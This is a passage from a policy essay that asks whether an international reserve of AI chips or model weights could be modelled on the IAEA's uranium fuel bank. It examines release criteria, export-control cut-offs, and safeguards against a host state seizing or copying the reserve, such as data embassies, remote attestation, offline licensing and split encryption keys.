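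Neither company would be a natural customer for an AI reserve. They need compute for training, and a reserve with the bank's budget would have very little of it. More importantly, the United States is denying them chips for national security reasons, as it would deny centrifuges to Iran. Governments that supported the restriction would be unlikely to donate to a reserve that undid it.

Friendlier countries have also lost access to AI models. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes a weekend on which the US government shut down Fable 5, then the leading model. The government was acting on domestic cybersecurity concerns, but it used export controls because they were the quickest tool, and US allies lost access as "collateral damage". Wan, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, describe a similar case. In June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including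 the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and Europe was then shut out of it. John Ritch complained that nobody could describe a law-abiding country that would need the fuel bank, but Europe comes close to fitting that description for an AI reserve.

Other countries may feel exposed because the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US government fears that companies will pass them on. American-owned customers in those countries can be exempt, so a Brazilian university would have to wait for a licence that an American company nearby might not need.

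The supply of AI computing power is also more concentrated than the supply of uranium enrichment. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). One company in Taiwan makes almost all the chips. A country that falls out with the United States has one obvious alternative, China, while a reactor operator that falls out with Russia can try several other suppliers.

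### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government cannot take back a copy already stored in another country. A country worried about being cut off can therefore build its own reserve of these weights now, for the price of the disks, without a treaty or an international official to approve withdrawals.

The substitute's quality depends on how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Stanford HAI (2026) reported in its annual survey of the field that the gap between open and closed models had reopened in 2025 after nearly closing the year before. A year's lag is tolerable for drafting letters or summarising medical notes, but it is a bigger problem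 for cyber defence, which Europe lost access to in June.

A downloaded model still needs chips to run, and new models will appear only while somebody is willing to publish them. Many of the strongest downloadable models come from Chinese companies, which are short of chips. Political decisions could also cut users off from later versions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a Chinese commerce ministry statement saying that nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry has an interest in promoting this account, but the account suggests that the United States and China depend on each other.

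An international store of model weights would add little by holding open models, which anyone can already download. Storing the best closed models would be far more useful, but their owners' businesses depend on keeping the weights private, and a single leak would permanently end their control. NTI's donors could buy uranium from Orano and Kazatomprom because those companies sell uranium, whereas no leading developer of closed models sells its weights to the public on comparable terms.

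The downloadable models are more useful to a reserve of chips. A member could bring an open model of its choice, and the operator would only have to supply the machines. The stock would then age like the chips in the second row of the table, costing roughly 2.4 times the going rate after two years.

### What people have proposed

Many writers have proposed sharing AI internationally, but few of their proposals are for a reserve. Most would give members regular access in return for good behaviour, with little provision for emergencies.

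The best-known version is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". The United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other states, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. A country that joined could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them, dedicated inference capacity, money, and help in building its own industry. Dedicated inference capacity is close to a compute reserve, though O'Keefe presents it as a continuing benefit. O'Keefe cites the IAEA as a precedent but does not mention the fuel bank.

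O'Keefe also points out that a country might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave the agreement with them, a problem the bank's founders did not face. Benefits must therefore be useful to the recipients and "robust to their defection". The bank's sixty cylinders of reactor fuel are fairly robust, because a buyer without an enrichment plant can only use them to fuel a reactor.

One well-known proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), does cite the fuel bank. It suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. It names the bank in passing as a precedent for an organisation that holds a powerful technology, alongside the international authority that American officials proposed for uranium in 1946. The paper appeared before anybody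 could know how the bank would fare in its first decade. It also suggests that a state might have to accept stricter regulation, or limits on military AI, before it could join, a use of access that the bank's rules forgo.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related arrangement, in which a US-led project would train a leading model on a jointly bought cluster of chips. Members could either use the model remotely or have the weights transferred to a licensed company in their own country. A footnote compares this with the "nuclear bank" that Eisenhower proposed in the 1950s, a forerunner of the Kazakh bank.

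The other proposals are further from a reserve:

- Wan and colleagues and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative want middle-sized powers to develop AI together, so that they own a supply and do not have to ask for one.
- *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses a shared cluster for safety research, on the model of the CERN physics laboratory or the International Space Station.
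- *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Sastry and colleagues that several states jointly build large-scale compute for poorer countries.
- Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, recommend "AI latency". The phrase borrows from nuclear strategy, where a latent power is a state that could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so.

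The fuel bank's donors hoped that states would rely on a guaranteed supply and never acquire the ability to enrich uranium themselves. Few people who write about AI for the middle powers seem to want that bargain, and the events of June 2026 probably did not make it more attractive.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites an argument that sharing could appeal to leading countries that want more of the world market. That would give them a commercial reason to offer cheap access, but little reason to guarantee it to a customer who had switched to a competitor.

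*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress the limits of the IAEA model. One limit they cite is that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

### The bank's release rules, rewritten for AI

A reserve would need rules on who may draw on it. The bank's criteria are a sensible starting point because diplomats have already debated them.

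| The bank's rule | A version for AI | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant belongs to the IAEA | The applicant belongs to the body that runs the reserve | No such body exists |
| A power plant has lost its LEU in exceptional circumstances | A named service has lost its model or its chips in exceptional circumstances | Companies withdraw models all the time, sometimes for safety |
| The state cannot get LEU anywhere else | The state cannot get a comparable model or comparable chips anywhere else | A weaker model is nearly always available |
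| Inspectors report no diversion of declared material | Inspectors report no misuse of declared chips and models | Nobody inspects, and copying leaves nothing missing |
| No safeguards issue is before the Board | No complaint is before the governing board | The main suppliers would sit on it |
| A comprehensive safeguards agreement is in force | An agreement covering all the country's large data centres is in force | No such treaty exists |

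**What counts as a disruption.** Reactors rarely lose their fuel supplier, but AI customers routinely lose access to models because developers retire old versions, change prices, ration capacity and close accounts. A reserve could respond only when a government forbids the supply, but it would then have to deal with cases like Fable 5, where the government had a security reason.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can break into hospital networks, and the developer's government orders the model offline everywhere. An allied country's tax office loses the service and applies to the reserve, which has a copy. Under the bank's logic, the country is blameless and should get the model, but the reserve would then be supplying a product that had just been withdrawn as dangerous. Nothing similar can happen with LEU, because the dangers of uranium enriched to 4.95% are already known. An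 AI reserve would need an exception for genuine safety withdrawals, and a supplier's government could then describe any cut-off as one.

The bank can test whether an applicant has another seller because LEU from different sellers is interchangeable. An applicant for AI could almost always download some model, so the same test, applied literally, would reject almost everyone. The reserve would have to define a comparable model, perhaps as one that scores within a set number of points of the lost model on an agreed benchmark. But scores are a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index. A hospital might reasonably object that a rival model with the same score makes more mistakes with its records.

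It would be better to ask whether the applicant's service can keep running. Answering that question would slow the decision, and delay matters more here than it does for a reactor. A power company knows its refuelling date a year or more ahead, but a call centre that depends on a remote model stops as soon as it loses the connection. The bank's customers might wait ten to thirteen months for finished fuel, and no online service would survive an outage that long.

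The reserve would therefore have to reverse the bank's order of events. A country would qualify in advance, perhaps once a year, and list the services it wanted covered. The country's engineers would test those services on the reserve's chips or on a second provider's model. If the country's usual supply failed, the reserve would start at once and examine the claim afterwards. A false claim would waste some computing time, a much smaller loss than thirty tonnes of uranium.

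Half of the rules in the table depend on safeguards, an inspection system that took decades to develop. Inspectors could count chips much as they weigh uranium, and Ho and colleagues mention inspections of large data centres as a partial equivalent. But people can use the same chips to design a vaccine or a virus, so inspectors who knew where the chips were would still know little about how they were being used. O'Keefe describes early proposals for chips that could prove how someone had used them, but warns that nobody yet knows how well they would stand up to a determined adversary.

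A modest reserve might do without most of this. If it lent a few hundred chips for a few months and kept them on its own premises, the borrower could do only limited harm with them. The safeguards could then cover only the loan, not the rest of the country's AI. This would resemble the 2009 draft of the fuel bank's rules, which the Board later tightened. One objection to that draft was that imported fuel frees a country's own uranium for weapons. Similarly, borrowing chips for hospitals would free a country's own chips for its army, though with a few hundred chips the effect would be small.

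An AI reserve could let the head of the agency decide whether to release supplies, as the fuel bank does. If eligibility were settled in advance, the head would have less to decide.

American law would still restrict the reserve. The IAEA's secretariat refused to let suppliers' export conditions follow the bank's uranium, but Washington has already attached such conditions to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule applies to chips wherever they are and covers later changes in how a data centre uses them, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. If the reserve used American chips to give a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of compute, it would need an American licence. The chips might also need a licence to reach the site, because the rule restores licensing for several groups of countries, and Kazakhstan belongs to one of them.

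The same rule abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights. But the government still stopped Fable 5 with export controls, so a reserve could not assume that it would be free to hold and release weights.

### Checking what a customer does with it

An AI reserve's customers would make promises roughly like those the fuel bank's customers make about their uranium. They would use the model only for the services they had listed, and would not retrain it to remove its safety limits, give it to anyone else, or distil it into a model of their own. Distilling it would be a little like extracting plutonium from spent fuel, because the customer would end up with something it could keep.

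With a contract, the provider could check most of this itself. It handles every request, so it can look for patterns that suggest distillation or an attempted cyberattack, and it can close the account. Z.AI's delays suggest that such defences have some effect, though Ho and colleagues warn that widely used models are hard to protect from imitation. But a government that moved its tax or health service to the reserve would give up some privacy, because a foreign company or an international agency could see what its officials asked.

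The operator of a chip reserve would know how many machines each customer was using and for how long. That should be enough to detect large-scale training, which occupies many chips together for weeks, whereas the computing used to answer the public's questions rises and falls with the time of day. To find out what the answers were for, the operator would have to inspect customers' work, which customers could reasonably refuse to allow.

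Once a customer has a model's weights on its own machines, nobody can check what it does with them. Inspectors could see whether a buyer of uranium had returned all its unused cylinders, but they could not tell whether a customer that returned a disk of weights had kept a copy.

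## Whether the host could take over an AI reserve

A customer that wants to copy a model's weights must first persuade the reserve to release them, but the host country can skip that step because the machines are on its territory, run on its electricity and depend on people who live under its laws.

Suppose an international body owns 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips in a data centre abroad, rents them out in ordinary times and recalls them when a member country loses its AI provider. Some years later, the host's government comes under pressure from a larger power, or wants the chips for itself.

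### What a host government could do to a data centre

The host's easiest option would be to switch the site off. With their servers and cooling, 1,000 such chips draw about two megawatts, nearly all from the local grid. Backup generators might run for a day or two before they needed more diesel, which would have to come along the host's roads. Cutting the internet cable would also cut off customers abroad, though the owner could restore service by satellite. A million words of text a second takes only about 50 megabits a second, which a few satellite terminals could carry, but the host's police could also remove the dishes.

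The government could instead use the reserve for itself. It could send police to remove the chips, or leave them in place and run its own work on them. It could threaten local staff with prison unless they handed over their passwords. It could also copy the weights and any data customers had sent.

| What the host does | Denial or appropriation | When the owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the power or the network | Denial | Within seconds |
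| Withdraws the operator's licence or turns staff away | Denial | Within hours |
| Removes the chips to use or sell them | Both | Within seconds of someone unplugging them |
| Runs its own work on the chips in place | Appropriation, and denial if members lose capacity | Probably soon, from the missing capacity |
| Makes staff open the system to its agents | Appropriation | Perhaps never |
| Copies the weights or the customers' data | Appropriation | Perhaps never |

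The last two rows have no counterpart in Oskemen, where an inspector can count the cylinders to check that none are missing. Copying a model leaves the original in place and working, so counting would not reveal the copying, and the owner cannot recall the copy. A three-terabyte model would take 40 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

A copy of a model's weights could be very valuable. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes weights as the product of everything that goes into training, including computing, prepared data and improvements in method. A thief can sometimes use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

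The bank's main protection is that Kazakhstan has little use for the uranium. An AI reserve would lack that protection, because almost any government could use the chips immediately or sell them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching countries that American rules bar from having them, including China.

The chips alone might still not be worth the scandal of stealing them. At the November 2026 rent, 1,000 of them would bring in about $63 million a year, and a host that stole them would risk losing access to American chips and repairs. The weights of a leading closed model would be far more valuable. A reserve that ran only published models would have no secret weights to steal, but it would still have to protect its chips and its customers' data.

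### The bank's protections in a data centre

The Host State Agreement's ban on search, seizure and interference would apply as well to AI chips as it does to uranium cylinders. The agreement also makes the IAEA's archives inviolable wherever they are, and its definition of archives includes computer data, so a similar treaty could cover model weights. Copying the weights would then be clearly illegal, but the owner could respond only after discovering it.

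The agreement does less to protect people. IAEA officials in Kazakhstan are immune from arrest, but under the IAEA's French text, officials who are Kazakh citizens have immunity only for their official words, acts and papers. Ulba's workers have no such protection. This matters little for uranium, because a frightened worker cannot secretly hand over a 2.9-tonne cylinder. But a frightened administrator with the right password could hand over an AI model from a desk. The owner should therefore keep passwords out of the host country. Administrators could log in from abroad, and local technicians would only replace broken parts.

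A data centre could keep a better log than Ulba does. Its computers could send abroad a record of each login and each door opening as it happened, before anybody on site could edit it. The log might not show that someone had attached equipment to a running machine.

Seals would be less useful on AI servers than on the uranium in Oskemen, which a thief would still have to enrich or sell. By the time the owner sees a broken seal on a server, the host may already have the model.

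Some minor clauses in the Host State Agreement would matter much more for an AI reserve. Kazakhstan must use its powers to provide electricity, high-speed internet and unobstructed satellite paths when the Director General reasonably asks. A data centre abroad could deliver computing power only through these services, so the treaty would need to set a deadline for the host to restore them.

Arbitration would come too late. Under the bank's rules, assembling a tribunal could take a year, while an outage would disrupt a tax office or hospital within minutes. If the host had copied a model, the tribunal could order it to delete the copy, but nobody could check that the host had done so.

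The owner could send the model weights to another country in under an hour. Moving the chips would take only a few lorries, but they would need a building with power, cooling and fast connections ready, and such space is scarce. The owner would therefore have to prepare a second site in advance.

### Estonia's computers in Luxembourg

Estonia already keeps some of its own computers in Luxembourg under legal immunity, an arrangement called a data embassy. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia wanted a backup abroad so that it could restore government services if its data centres at home failed. The two prime ministers signed the treaty in June 2017. Euronews (2019) reported that Estonia moved its first four databases there in June 2019, including the land and business registries, and planned to move six more by September.

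Estonia and Luxembourg's *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017) resembles the bank's treaty in several ways, but it is stricter about information:

- No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, though the treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency.
- Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and its data count as state archives.
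- Estonia may use any encryption, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications.
- Either side may end the agreement on 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg may then hand the equipment and data only to a representative of Estonia.
- If a side has not appointed its arbitrator within three months of a request for arbitration, the other may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do so.

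The handover clause deals with a problem the bank does not have. If Estonia's government were overthrown or driven into exile, someone might come to Luxembourg and falsely claim to speak for it. Luxembourg must then protect the data as it would its own archives until a legal representative appears.

Nothing public suggests that Luxembourg has ever interfered with the site, but it has had little reason to. The two countries are allies in the European Union and NATO. Luxembourg stores data for both organisations, and a breach of the agreement with Estonia could damage that business. Estonia also keeps the originals at home, so losing the backup would hurt only if its own systems failed at the same time. Monaco, which covers about two square kilometres and has nowhere safe of its own for a backup, signed a similar agreement in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies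 in Luxembourg*.

A data embassy mostly stores data, but an AI reserve also has to process it. Governments have started to extend data embassies to computing. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) sets out a framework for such arrangements and distinguishes treaties from host laws that let foreign customers remain under their own country's law. A host law is quicker to adopt. Bahrain has had one since 2018, while the United Arab Emirates has made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, as Computer Weekly reported.

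Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law offers the most generous terms. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* reports that a foreign government could set up a "private hub" in the kingdom under the foreign government's own law, with inviolable data, immunity for appointed staff and protected communications. But the law firm Pinsent Masons points to a clause under which nothing in the law may prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. A government under pressure could use that clause to justify almost anything. A host can also repeal its own law without the consent of the governments using it. The bank's treaty gives Kazakhstan no such clause and binds it for ten years at a time, so the founders of an AI reserve would do better to insist on a treaty.

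### Locks that the host does not control

An owner can also make a stolen reserve useless, as encryption already does for stored weights. If the owner keeps the key abroad, the host can copy the file but not read it. The World Economic Forum's framework calls for encryption "without intermediary keys", so that no intermediary company has a key that a court could demand.

This works only while the model is idle. To run it, a chip has to decrypt the weights, and for that the key must enter the host country. (Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for large models.) Chip makers handle this step with a secure enclave, a walled-off part of the hardware that the site's own administrators cannot normally read. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered a version since the H100. The owner would release the key in stages:

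1. The chip measures the software it has loaded and produces a short fingerprint of it.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The owner, abroad, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the owner sends the decryption key, which only the enclave can read.

Engineers call this remote attestation. It would expose a host that quietly installed its own software, because the fingerprint would change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) found that many AI chips can already do the cryptography, but that it is unclear how well they would resist a determined attacker. It estimated that dependable versions would take one to three years.

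These products protect poorly against an attacker like the host. The think tank CNAS (2024) noted that manufacturers do not typically design commercial security of this kind to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. A government that has seized a data centre has the machines, as much time as it wants and probably a national laboratory. The owner could refuse to send new keys, but the machines might still hold the ones already in use.

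*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a proposal for stronger hardware, called flexHEG. It would add a small processor to each AI chip to check how people use the chip, and put both in an enclosure to protect them from tampering. A simpler enclosure would only show afterwards that someone had opened it. A more ambitious one would permanently disable the chip before an intruder could extract its secret keys.

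A reserve abroad would need the self-disabling version, but a host that wanted only to deny the reserve to others could trigger the mechanism on purpose, and a careless technician might trigger it by accident. Either way, the owner would lose its chips, though its secrets would stay safe. The design is also not yet a product. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the same proposal, says that several technical problems remain unsolved.

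Chips could also be built to slow down unless someone renewed their licences. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed this under the name "offline licensing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A host that seized 1,000 chips would have the computing power of ten once the licences ran out. The licence does not need a constant connection, so someone could carry it to the site on a disk, and the host could not stop the chips just by cutting the cable.

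Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes enforcement built into AI chips as largely theoretical. New hardware takes years to design and longer to replace the old. Cloud companies, by contrast, already routinely suspend customers' accounts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports RAND's conclusion that chips with built-in enforcement are possible in principle but may take several years to deploy. It also describes RAND's proposal for networking limits that would stop anyone from joining seized chips into a large cluster, which would make them less useful for training.

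Location checks may arrive sooner, because Congress is considering them as a way to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, such as inspections or signals that a chip sends to servers at known locations. The timing of those signals limits how far the chip can be from the servers. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company put nothing in writing.

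Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also lets periodic inspections satisfy the requirement, but these give smugglers time to prepare. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

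Location checks would help a reserve's owner trace chips that the host had moved and resold, but would not reveal that the host had taken over the building and left the chips in place. CSET found that a system of signals would be affordable but have "significant shortcomings", and that inspectors would still have to follow up its leads.

These locks make the reserve useless to anyone who steals it, but they don't keep the service running, so they don't deter a host that only wants to cut off a customer.

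### Dividing the key among several holders

Whoever holds the key can also lose it, sell it or give in to threats. The owner can reduce this risk by splitting the key among several holders so that a fixed number must agree before anyone can use it.

The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on a fact from school algebra. Three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a parabola that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x + 2x², and gives each of five holders one point on it:

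- Holder 1 gets 12, holder 2 gets 21, holder 3 gets 34, holder 4 gets 51 and holder 5 gets 72.
- Holders 1, 2 and 3 together can recover the secret, because 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.
- Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing useful, since for every possible secret there is a parabola that passes through both their points.

Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that reveals no hints, but the logic is the same. If any three of five holders must agree, a host that has captured two cannot unlock the reserve, and two holders cannot block it by refusing. In general, when any k of n holders must agree, an attacker has to capture k of them to unlock the reserve, and blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals.

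| Rule | Captured holders needed to unlock | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |

The three-of-five rule protects equally against theft and obstruction. Theft is less of a danger for a reserve of published models, so its rule could let any two of the five unlock it. Four would then have to refuse before a customer lost its supply.

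The last row comes from a proposal with a different purpose, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group Forethought presents as work in progress. It imagines nine founding countries jointly building AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds would have to agree to unlock them. The United States would be the main host, with half the data centres and 52% of the votes, and the weights are split to stop it from taking over the project. A similar arrangement could start smaller. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses chips that would need several parties' signatures before a very large training run could begin.

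Splitting the key protects a model until the holders unlock it. Once three of the five have approved its use, a working copy exists inside the host's borders, and only the enclave keeps the host from taking it. The protection also depends on the holders being independent. If three of them are close allies of one great power, that power could get the model unlocked by persuading them alone.

### Spreading the machines over several hosts

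The owner can protect members against a host cutting the power by dividing the chips among sites with different hosts. Suppose members need 1,000 chips' worth of computing even if any one of N equal sites drops out. The other N − 1 sites must cover the whole need, so each must have 1,000 / (N − 1) chips, and the total is N / (N − 1) times the need. Two sites would need 1,000 chips each, or 2,000 in total, which would cost about $126 million a year at the November rent. Three sites would need 500 each, or 1,500 in total, which would cost about $94 million. The owner could recover some of that by renting out the spare chips to customers who accept interruptions.

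The same arithmetic applies to uranium. If the IAEA had stored its sixty cylinders in three countries, twenty in each, it could lose any one site and still supply two reactor reloads.

More sites also mean more governments that could copy whatever the reserve holds. For illustration, the table gives each host a 2% chance per year of blocking its site and a separate 2% chance per year of copying the weights. It assumes that hosts act independently.

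| Equal sites | Capacity, as a multiple of the need | Chance of a shortfall in a year | Chance that at least one host copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.12% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.38% | 9.6% |

Using three sites instead of one makes a shortfall about seventeen times less likely but theft about three times more likely. That tradeoff is good for published models, which nobody needs to steal, but poor for the weights of a leading closed model. An owner with both kinds could run the published models at every site and the closed one only at its most trusted site.

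The shortfall figures are too optimistic if one outside power can put pressure on several hosts at once. Choosing hosts from rival camps would reduce that risk, though American rules might keep the chips out of some of those countries. Each host would also need a treaty, and the IAEA took four years to find one host and agree terms with it. Governments that want to control AI hardware would also prefer few sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping chips in a small number of large data centres that governments can track and offering everyone else remote access. Three or five large sites could spread the reserve among several hosts and still be few enough to track.

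### Who restrains the owner

Each of these measures shifts control from the host to somebody else. If the chips need a licence to run, whoever signs the licences can shut down the reserve from another continent, whereas the IAEA cannot disable its uranium in Kazakhstan.

The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), shows how a country can lose access to AI without its own government or any data centre host doing anything. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted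 some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The interruption lasted nineteen days. The government's worry about cybersecurity was serious, because somebody had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. But the government published no criteria, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that it had not disclosed the order itself. By contrast, a country can read the bank's five criteria in advance.

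A reserve that relied on a contract with an American developer would have stopped on the same day. A reserve with its own chips might have stopped too, depending on who ran them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues surveyed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share by value was 56%. A government can claim authority over its companies' conduct abroad, so Washington and the host might both give orders to the same site.

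Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not amount to control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing treaties. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and their data stop in 2024. Even so, it would be hard for a reserve to hire a neutral operator, because companies from countries other than the United States, China and the host accounted for almost none of the investment's value.

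The chip makers' governments would also have some control over the reserve. *The Closing Window* proposes requiring chips to prove their location in order to function, which would let whoever ran the checking system disable chips anywhere. CSET recommends having a trusted third party run the system to avoid conflicts of interest, but the American export control bureau would certify that party.

If the owner of an AI reserve could switch it off at will, its members would probably build their own systems, as countries did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did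 so despite its alliance with the United States.

Forethought's plan would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres, so that the United States could not seize the project. If any one leader could use a switch alone, the chance of a shutdown would rise with every new member. That is tolerable if the main fear is a runaway project, but dangerous in a reserve, whose members fear losing supply. Stopping a reserve should therefore take at least as many signatures as starting it.

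The length of the licences matters as well. A host that seized the site would have the chips until the current licence ran out, and hostile key holders would have to wait just as long before they could cut off the members. If the holders issued a new 90-day licence every month, the chips would always have between 60 and 90 days left. A thief would get at most about $15.5 million worth of computing from 1,000 chips:

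1,000 chips × $7.19 × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ $15.5 million

In return, members would have at least two months to find another provider if the holders turned against them. Weekly licences would cut the possible theft to $1.2 million and the warning to a few days. For a reserve that runs published models, the longer licence is better. A dangerous flaw like the one reported in June would call for a shorter licence, or for a rule that let a large majority of holders stop a particular model while the chips continued to run others.

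Members of an AI reserve would also need a way to challenge a refusal. Only the IAEA and Kazakhstan can use the arbitration clause in the Host State Agreement, so a country whose request the Director General has wrongly refused cannot use it. This matters less for the uranium bank because a refused country can usually buy uranium elsewhere, and the IAEA gains nothing by keeping the uranium. But the owner of an AI reserve could be a group of governments with their own AI companies and their own disputes with the applicant. A treaty could let an applicant appeal a refusal to an arbitrator who had to rule within days, and could keep the service running in the meantime.
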